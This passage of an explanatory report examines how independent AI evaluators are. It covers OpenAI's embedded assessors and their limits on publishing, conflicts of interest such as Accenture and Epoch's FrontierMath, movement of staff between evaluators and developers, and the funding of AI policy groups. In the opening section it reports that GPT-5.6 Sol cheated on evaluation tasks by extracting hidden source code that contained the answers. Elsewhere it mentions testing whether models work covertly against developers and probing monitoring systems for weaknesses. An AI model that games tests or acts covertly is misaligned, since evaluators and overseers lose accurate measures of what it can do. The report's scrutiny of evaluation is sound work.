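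OpenAI did approve some unflattering findings. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

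| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR's own measurement had failed, its conclusion depended more on the developer's data. This can happen even when the developer is honest and the evaluator's judgment is independent.

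This assessment differs from the Anthropic one mainly in what would have happened if the findings had been much worse. Anthropic could redact evidence but could not stop METR from disclosing the redactions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on an informal understanding about conclusions that OpenAI could legally have blocked. The overall verdict was reassuring, which made the understanding easy to honour, and we don't know how OpenAI would have treated an alarming verdict.

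### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their work:

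- Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Within that run, it can set its own priorities. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems.
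- Transluce will review the company's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an outside check, as Mowshowitz also notes. The other three intend to tell the public what they find, so the conditions on their work matter more.

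One of the main benefits of working inside a company is being able to talk to its employees, but OpenAI has restricted this for Apollo. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee without approval therefore couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

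Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for logs that prove the claim. If OpenAI had not provided those logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

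A decent reason for attestation is that a casual remark may be wrong, and the company should have a chance to correct it. But a right to correct remarks would be enough for that. Under the present rule, the company can keep even an accurate remark out of the report if Apollo has no other proof.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has the right to explain such limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency". This right is valuable because it makes restrictions visible, but it can't replace the missing evidence, and readers have to judge for themselves how much a restriction should lower their confidence.

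Transluce published its terms in more detail. It accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This promise is unusually useful because readers would see a list of refusals even if OpenAI refused everything that might reveal a problem.

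Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If an internal model deceived testers three times as often as the released ones, the public report would omit that finding. This gap seems serious, given Apollo's argument about internal use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent and can take disputes to it directly, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI organization.

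### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx compared their position to that of an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling separate commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention what Altman had said in September.

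OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, or ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

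The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Even Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the two organizations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. If the approved list and the ban on reporting about internal models are still in place then, they will be much harder to defend as temporary.

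### Three dismissals

OpenAI's employees already had reasons to be careful about what they told evaluators. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they had already given their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

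OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details, Chan reports. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

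Balesni's case seems different, so it would be wrong to describe all three dismissals as punishment for leaks to METR. He was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI and Korbak could both be partly right. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something he shouldn't, and a company can apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to someone who has caused it trouble. An outsider can't decide between these accounts without knowing what Korbak shared, what he had permission to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

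The dismissals could make evaluators less likely to discover problems even if OpenAI was fully justified. Employees who don't know exactly what the rules allow them to say will probably say less than they could. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's account of their departure had already discouraged open disagreement. METR kept its access. It published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and OpenAI chose it again in November. So an evaluator can stay on good terms with a company while the employees it depends on become more guarded, and its reports might not reveal this.

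### Telling a justified limit from a protective one

Some limits on what evaluators publish are necessary. Publishing a full list of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help people evade it. Describing how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same, which should also worry people who fear a race between developers. Confidentiality can also help an evaluator learn more, because companies will show more to people who can't publish what they see. METR itself thinks it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details.

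But an evaluator can sometimes test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported such a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the code that would run in a secure area of Google's hardware. The encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions were then loaded into that area, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google kept its model private and could not train on the questions. This method works for question-and-answer tests, but it would not have helped METR with its interviews or with company records that are sensitive in themselves.

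A reader can start by checking whether the stated reason for a restriction explains it. Confidentiality explains why OpenAI's lawyers needed to read METR's draft on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the communications team, whose job is to look after the company's public image, had to approve it.

Another useful test is whether a smaller restriction would have protected the same secret. A company could replace an exact figure with a range, or agree to release the evidence after a year, when competitors would gain less from it. OpenAI could let Transluce say whether an internal model was more deceptive than the released ones without revealing anything about how the internal model was built. If a developer rejects every such compromise, the restriction is more likely meant to protect its reputation.

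A developer that applies a confidentiality rule honestly should also remove favourable passages at the same rate as unfavourable ones. Readers can't usually test this with a single report, but evaluators could publish how many passages a developer removed and how many of those were unfavourable to it. If 30 of 100 sensitive passages in the drafts were unfavourable, but the developer removed 20 passages and 18 of them were unfavourable, it would be hard to believe that confidentiality was the only reason.

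Finally, the developer could show the full evidence to someone who has no stake in the company and is obliged to keep it secret. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, and Liam Byrne has asked for a confidential copy for his committee in the House of Commons. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could speed up other developers. That is a strong reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason not to show them to a few legislators under strict conditions. The main remaining risk would be a leak, which Anthropic could make less likely by having the committee read the report on Anthropic's premises without taking a copy.

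## What happens when evaluators do business with developers or move between jobs?

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish may still want something else from a developer, such as a sales partnership, an investment or a job for one of its staff. Several such ties became public between 2024 and 2026. Nobody has shown that any of them changed a finding, but some are much more worrying than others.

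### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity.

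The two companies were already close partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, making Accenture the tool's largest customer. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to corporate IT heads and develop others for banks, healthcare companies and governments. Both companies had publicised all this nine months before the evaluation deal.

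Accenture is both a customer and a sales partner of Anthropic. In DeAngelo's terms, this may make it more likely to discover a problem with Claude, because its own developers rely on it, but less likely to report the problem, because a damning public report would make the joint products harder to sell. The conflict would be worse if Claude were the only AI that Accenture sold, but BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier.

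The evaluation money is small for Accenture. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year. The money could matter far more to Faculty, whose managers will run the work and have to keep the client happy. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors also seem to have valued the deal at more than its fees.

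American rules would not let a financial auditor have a partnership like this with a company it audits. In the 1990s, the accounting firm Ernst & Young had a similar partnership with the software company PeopleSoft, which it audited. Its consultants earned large sums installing PeopleSoft's products for other clients, and the two companies also had a deal to sell software together. In 2004 a judge at the SEC barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months. The case concerned the business relationship, not errors in PeopleSoft's accounts, so the firm was punished only for failing to appear independent.

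*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluator's work directly, though the company says the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government. To its credit, Anthropic said this in the announcement itself. Its main defence is that nothing better exists yet, but it could have loosened its control without waiting for an industry fund or a new law. It could have given the money to an outside board and let the board choose the evaluator, set the fee and decide on renewal. It could also have chosen a firm that doesn't sell Claude.

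Accenture as a whole could pass the financial part of Anthropic's own test of independence and still have a strong interest in Claude's success. Because of that interest, serious criticism of Anthropic from Accenture would be very credible. Readers would learn much less from a clean report, unless it included enough evidence for someone else to check its findings.

### Goodfire

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has ties to two rival developers. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named it as one of its four embedded assessors. OpenAI had also considered buying it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its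 AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly declined the offer because it thought it could do more good on its own.

These two ties could bias Goodfire in opposite directions. Anthropic's stake could give Goodfire a reason to be hard on OpenAI, or make OpenAI reluctant to show Goodfire sensitive material. The stake is probably a weak influence, because Anthropic was one investor among several and the public announcements don't suggest it has any control over Goodfire. A possible sale to OpenAI for over $5 billion is a much stronger influence, and it gives Goodfire a reason to favour OpenAI. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that money doesn't decide everything it does. But its founders and investors now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and OpenAI could ask again.

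OpenAI also has a personal tie to Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Altman's interest may partly explain why OpenAI wanted Goodfire as an assessor, and it is also a reason to think Goodfire will do the job well.

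This matters mainly because OpenAI lists Goodfire as an independent assessor, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, when its role is closer to a contractor's. A government official should count three outside checks on OpenAI rather than four, and treat anything Goodfire publishes as a supplier's account of work for a customer.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over a hidden tie concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than sixty mathematicians helped write its problems, which were very hard and unpublished. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

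Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI, besides giving money, had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set that Epoch AI was holding back. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known this. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of them had told her they were unaware OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most were unsure they would have contributed if they had known.

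Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

The secrecy did more damage than the funding. A developer has an obvious use for a difficult test, and if Epoch AI had named its customer at the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part and readers could have treated the 25% score with more caution. The verbal agreement was also weak protection. OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose between versions of a model, much as banks used the rating agencies' software to adjust CDOs before asking for a rating.

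The held-back solutions offer a partial check. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen than on the rest, OpenAI has probably gained from seeing them. Suppose there are 250 shared problems and 50 held back, that the two sets are equally hard, and that a model's true success rate on both is 25%. The gap between its two scores then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{250} + \tfrac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 0.067.$$

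A gap would need to be at least about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A model that had memorised solutions would easily produce a gap that large. A developer that had only picked the version that scored best on the shared problems might gain three or four points, which the check would usually miss.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI's December test had used an earlier version of the model, more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, so this result doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated. Publishing it does count in Epoch AI's favour, because it embarrassed the customer that had paid for the benchmark.

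Epoch AI also changed its practice and now states on its benchmark pages what OpenAI paid for and can see. When it added a harder tier of 50 problems in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it withheld the solutions to 20 of them from OpenAI, a much larger share than before. Readers can now decide whether to discount OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, which they could not do in December 2024.

In the same month as the o3 test, Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks and sells them to AI developers. Writing a good test of an AI model takes much the same skills as writing a good training task. People who make benchmarks can therefore expect developers to become their customers or employers later, even if their current organization takes no money from developers.

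### Job talks during an assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the clearest case of a conflict of interest involving an evaluator's possible next job. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about working there, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures. METR had also answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator worked for the developer at the same time. The answer was accurate, since talks are not employment, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the conflict.

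METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks in the assessment, since it could have completed the checklist truthfully without mentioning them. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. The team's work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, so the evaluator could have done as much as 40% of it if he or she worked on the project throughout.

A future employee of Anthropic could have reasons to favor either answer. Finding rapid acceleration supports the company's case for a legal speed limit and might also impress investors before its planned stock-market listing. Finding slower progress would make its models seem less dangerous. The pressure may have been more about tone, or how hard to push for a document that Anthropic was reluctant to share, than about the headline number.

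One person's judgment could also affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but that its estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it was tentative. Anyone with the data could recalculate a benchmark trend, while the 80% estimate depended much more on how the team weighed interviews, surveys and internal records, most of which readers can't see.

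Other professions have a simple rule for this. Under the American accountants' code of conduct, an auditor who discusses a job with a client must promptly tell the audit firm and leave the engagement until the talks are over. US federal law also prohibits officials from working on matters that affect an organization with which they are negotiating for a job. A small evaluator might struggle to lose someone in the middle of an eleven-week project, but that is a small problem compared with the doubt that such talks cast on the rest of the team's work. If METR couldn't spare the evaluator, it could have asked a colleague to redo the most subjective parts and disclosed that it had done so.

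### Former staff and consultants

People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered OpenAI in February and March 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the report credits Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure, but that its independence checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI. Cunningham had written publicly about his move, so METR was not concealing it, but an official reading the report would have had to look elsewhere to learn of it.

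A former employee may be biased against the company rather than toward it. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that when Cunningham left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message about a tension between rigorous economic research and acting as the company's advocacy arm. If that report is right, a reader might worry that he would be too harsh on OpenAI, but the disclosure would be useful either way. A reader would also want to know whether he still held OpenAI shares, which would be a much more direct conflict than old friendships or grievances.

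Bak-Coleman reports that Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI as a consultant on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and that OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other AI models behave in conversations about mental health. Auditors worry about "self-review", in which people check their own earlier work and are reluctant to find fault with it. That concern is mild here, because persuasion and mental health are different subjects and a consultant has less loyalty to a company than an employee with shares. It would be serious if an evaluator had helped design the safeguard being tested.

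Scientific journals commonly ask authors to disclose ties from the past few years. According to Bak-Coleman, *PNAS* uses 48 months, a period that would have covered Cunningham's job at OpenAI. Such disclosure takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from working.

Friendships are harder to deal with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic under the standards for financial auditors, and points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

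Gyges is right that such ties can matter, but that doesn't mean METR as a whole should step aside. American rules on auditors' families cover spouses, dependants and other close relatives, although a broader standard also depends on whether a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's objectivity. The usual remedy is to keep the person with the tie off the work. METR could do the same for anyone who lives with, or has recently dated, an employee of the company under review. Sharing a building is different because it affects all the staff. They probably find it more awkward to criticise people they meet at lunch, and METR could end the arrangement by moving.

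### What rating agencies show about job moves

Credit rating analysts often go on to work for companies or banks whose debt they have rated. Economists have examined the ratings these analysts gave before they moved, and the two main studies seem to disagree.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join firms they had been rating. It compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with another agency's ratings of the same firm, since real changes in the firm's finances would affect both. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and those ratings became less informative when judged against market measures of the firms' credit quality. The same analysts did not inflate their ratings of other firms, so they are unlikely to have been generally more generous or less skilled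 than their colleagues.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) followed the careers of Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt, such as bundles of mortgages. Those later hired by the investment banks that sold these products had been more accurate than their colleagues. Banks apparently wanted accurate analysts, which gave analysts who hoped for such a job a reason to do careful work.

Both findings can be true, because an analyst can be unusually accurate about most debt and still be too generous to one future employer. Suppose an analyst covers twenty firms, and the hope of a better job leads the analyst to rate nineteen more carefully and inflate the rating of the twentieth. Investors as a group may be better off, but anyone who lends to the twentieth firm is worse off.

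AI evaluators are less likely to produce that favourable balance because they cover so few companies. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five developers. If a METR researcher hoped to work for one of them, a fifth of that person's work could be biased, and much more if they spent several months inside that company. The company would also be one of the developers that governments most want to know about.

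Kempf's result depends on employers rewarding accuracy, and AI developers probably reward part of it. The METR researcher who found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems demonstrated skills that any developer would want to hire. Developers have less reason to reward someone for publishing a damaging conclusion. The prospect of a job may therefore encourage evaluators to find problems but report them privately, which would help the developer more than the public.

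### Cooling-off periods and former insiders' expertise

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it evaluates. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a public company if one of the company's top executives or finance chiefs worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. European rules stop a credit rating analyst from taking a senior management post at a company within six months of rating it. When an analyst leaves a rating agency for a company he or she has rated, American law instead requires the agency to check the previous year's ratings for bias and correct them if necessary.

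OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessments. This is sensible, since its assessors will spend weeks or months beside potential employers. Evaluators setting such rules themselves and applying them to every developer would be better still, because a company can waive its own rule when it wants to hire someone, and its rule doesn't stop a rival from making an offer.

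A waiting period only slightly reduces the value of a very well-paid job. Someone who expects to earn an extra $400,000 a year for ten years would lose a tenth of that gain by waiting one year. The wait helps more by weakening the link between a particular report and a particular job offer. By the time the evaluator can start, other people may have found mistakes in the report, and the manager who liked it may have left.

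Longer bans have serious drawbacks. Evaluators already struggle to hire because developers pay so much more, and a two-year ban on moving to a developer would make the job less attractive to the people best at it. If Kempf's finding applies to AI, the ban would also weaken one incentive to do accurate work. If former developer employees had to wait two years before evaluating the company, they would know about systems it had since replaced.

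That knowledge can be very valuable. Someone who has worked on a training run knows which logs exist, which problems staff complain about in private and which reassuring statistic is easy to produce. An outsider might spend half of a six-week visit learning this. To apply DeAngelo's formula again, suppose a team without former insiders has a 45% chance of finding a serious flaw and a 95% chance of reporting it, while adding a former insider would raise the first figure to 70% but lower the second to 80%. The team's quality would rise from 0.43 to 0.56. If the former insider still held shares and the chance of reporting fell to 50%, quality would drop to 0.35. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that evaluators should recruit former insiders, provided they sell their shares and don't control what the team reports.

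An evaluator can divide the work between staff with and without recent ties to a developer. Bak-Coleman describes a similar rule for the panels that write American guidelines for heart doctors. A panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A former OpenAI engineer at METR could likewise tell colleagues where to look and explain what they find, while people without a recent tie decide whether the evidence supports OpenAI's claims and what the report will say about them. This would not work for someone still negotiating for a job at the company, because even advice about where to look could steer the team away from a problem.

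## How are AI policy organizations funded, and does the money shape their advice?

Policy organizations work mostly from public information, so they rarely need a developer's permission to publish. But much of their funding comes from people who have a strong view about AI, a large investment in it, or both.

### Philanthropy

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These totals don't separate policy work from technical research, so they don't show how much pays for advice to governments. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new technical research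 organization. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it also directed over $200 million from other donors across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Having more donors makes Coefficient Giving less dependent on one couple, but it helps a think tank seeking a grant less, because the same staff still decide which grants to make. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. No other philanthropic funder of AI safety gave nearly as much in 2025, so a group that Coefficient Giving turns down may struggle to replace the money.

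### Industry money and the fight over state laws

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The rest went to "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on such spending, but anyone can check the amount given to super PACs against federal filings.

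The first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

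That condition is weaker than it sounds. If a group had planned to spend $5 million of its own on research and Anthropic now pays for that research, the group can spend its $5 million on something else. The condition works only if the group's other donors have also restricted their gifts, or if the group would not have done the research without Anthropic's money.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost in June. His loss could discourage legislators in other states from pursuing similar bills, even if no one threatens them directly.

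However, the spending may also have backfired. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and people who follow campaign finance told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. The committees then lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

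The industry's main argument against state laws is that developers should face one federal standard. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for a single federal approach "rather than a patchwork of state laws". The concern is reasonable because fifty sets of rules could conflict, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. But if Congress passes nothing, blocking state laws leaves developers with no rules. One way to test whether an industry-funded group mainly wants uniform rules, rather than weak ones, is to ask whether it would accept a strict federal law.

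Campaign ads reveal little about what these donors want. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that AI super PACs had praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. It did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

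Nobody expects a super PAC to be independent, but a nonprofit that shares some of its donors and also tries to persuade officials is harder to judge. For example, Public First Action launched a $15 million project in July 2026 to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A Republican staff member who hears from the project should know that Anthropic is a donor, though the project's arguments may still be right.

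### Government money

Governments also pay think tanks through grants and research contracts, and officials can use that relationship to press a group about its opinions. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned the Future of Privacy Forum about its support for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and its use of federal grants, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Congress has good reason to ask how a group spends public money, but a think tank that saw this might hesitate to praise a policy that the next administration could dislike.

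### Four ways that money can matter

- Selection. A donor funds people who already agree with it, and they can then hire more staff and reach more officials.
- Agenda-setting. A donor pays for work on one subject, so researchers spend less time on others.
- Self-censorship. Staff avoid or soften work that might upset a donor, without anyone asking them to.
- Direct editing. A donor gets a group to change a report, withdraw it or dismiss its author.

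Direct editing is the most obvious breach of independence, and it is likely to leave evidence such as emails. Self-censorship may leave none.

Donors can change what officials hear by choosing which experts to fund, even if every expert is honest. Suppose ten think tanks each employ one AI specialist, and two of the ten specialists want the government to license advanced AI. A donor then pays for those two specialists' think tanks to hire five more specialists each, all of whom agree with them. The share of specialists who favour licensing rises from 20% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. A senator's office that consulted the specialists would think expert opinion had shifted.

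### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a large research organization that advises the US government, has been at the centre of the main dispute over philanthropic funding. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). Another $10.5 million followed in October (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Two later gifts of $2.5 million each, one recorded by Open Philanthropy and the other in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, bring the total to $21 million. That is small compared with RAND's income of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it could be a large share of what RAND spends on AI policy.

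On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed the executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies working on the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

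Cruz is a partisan critic, and his letter also accuses RAND of helping with censorship. But RAND was involved in the order. Matheny told his staff in October that their analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but not that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, denied that it did in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), saying that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. The timing also suggests that Open Philanthropy chose RAND for views its staff already held. Alstott was already circulating a proposal to license advanced AI in April 2023,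 the month of the first gift, and Open Philanthropy said it made that gift because it admired Matheny's past work.

That past work had also depended on Open Philanthropy. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from the same funder between 2019 and 2021. It is therefore hard to find a time when his AI policy work was unconnected to the donor's money, and an outsider can't tell how much his views would have differed without it.

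Critics also argue that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors, and that Open Philanthropy had ties to both. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules on the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition makes it less likely that the campaign for licensing was a favour to Anthropic, though a rule can help a company that opposes it.

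Alstott's handling of the licensing proposal is a more specific reason for concern. He said he had shared it with about forty congressional staffers, told other recipients that it was "not a RAND report", and asked them to keep it and its attribution off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the proposal was not yet final. Drafts often circulate privately, but outsiders can't challenge a proposal or ask who paid for the work if they don't know it exists.

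### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023, its fellows worked for the three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. Another fellow, who came straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote an AI licensing plan.

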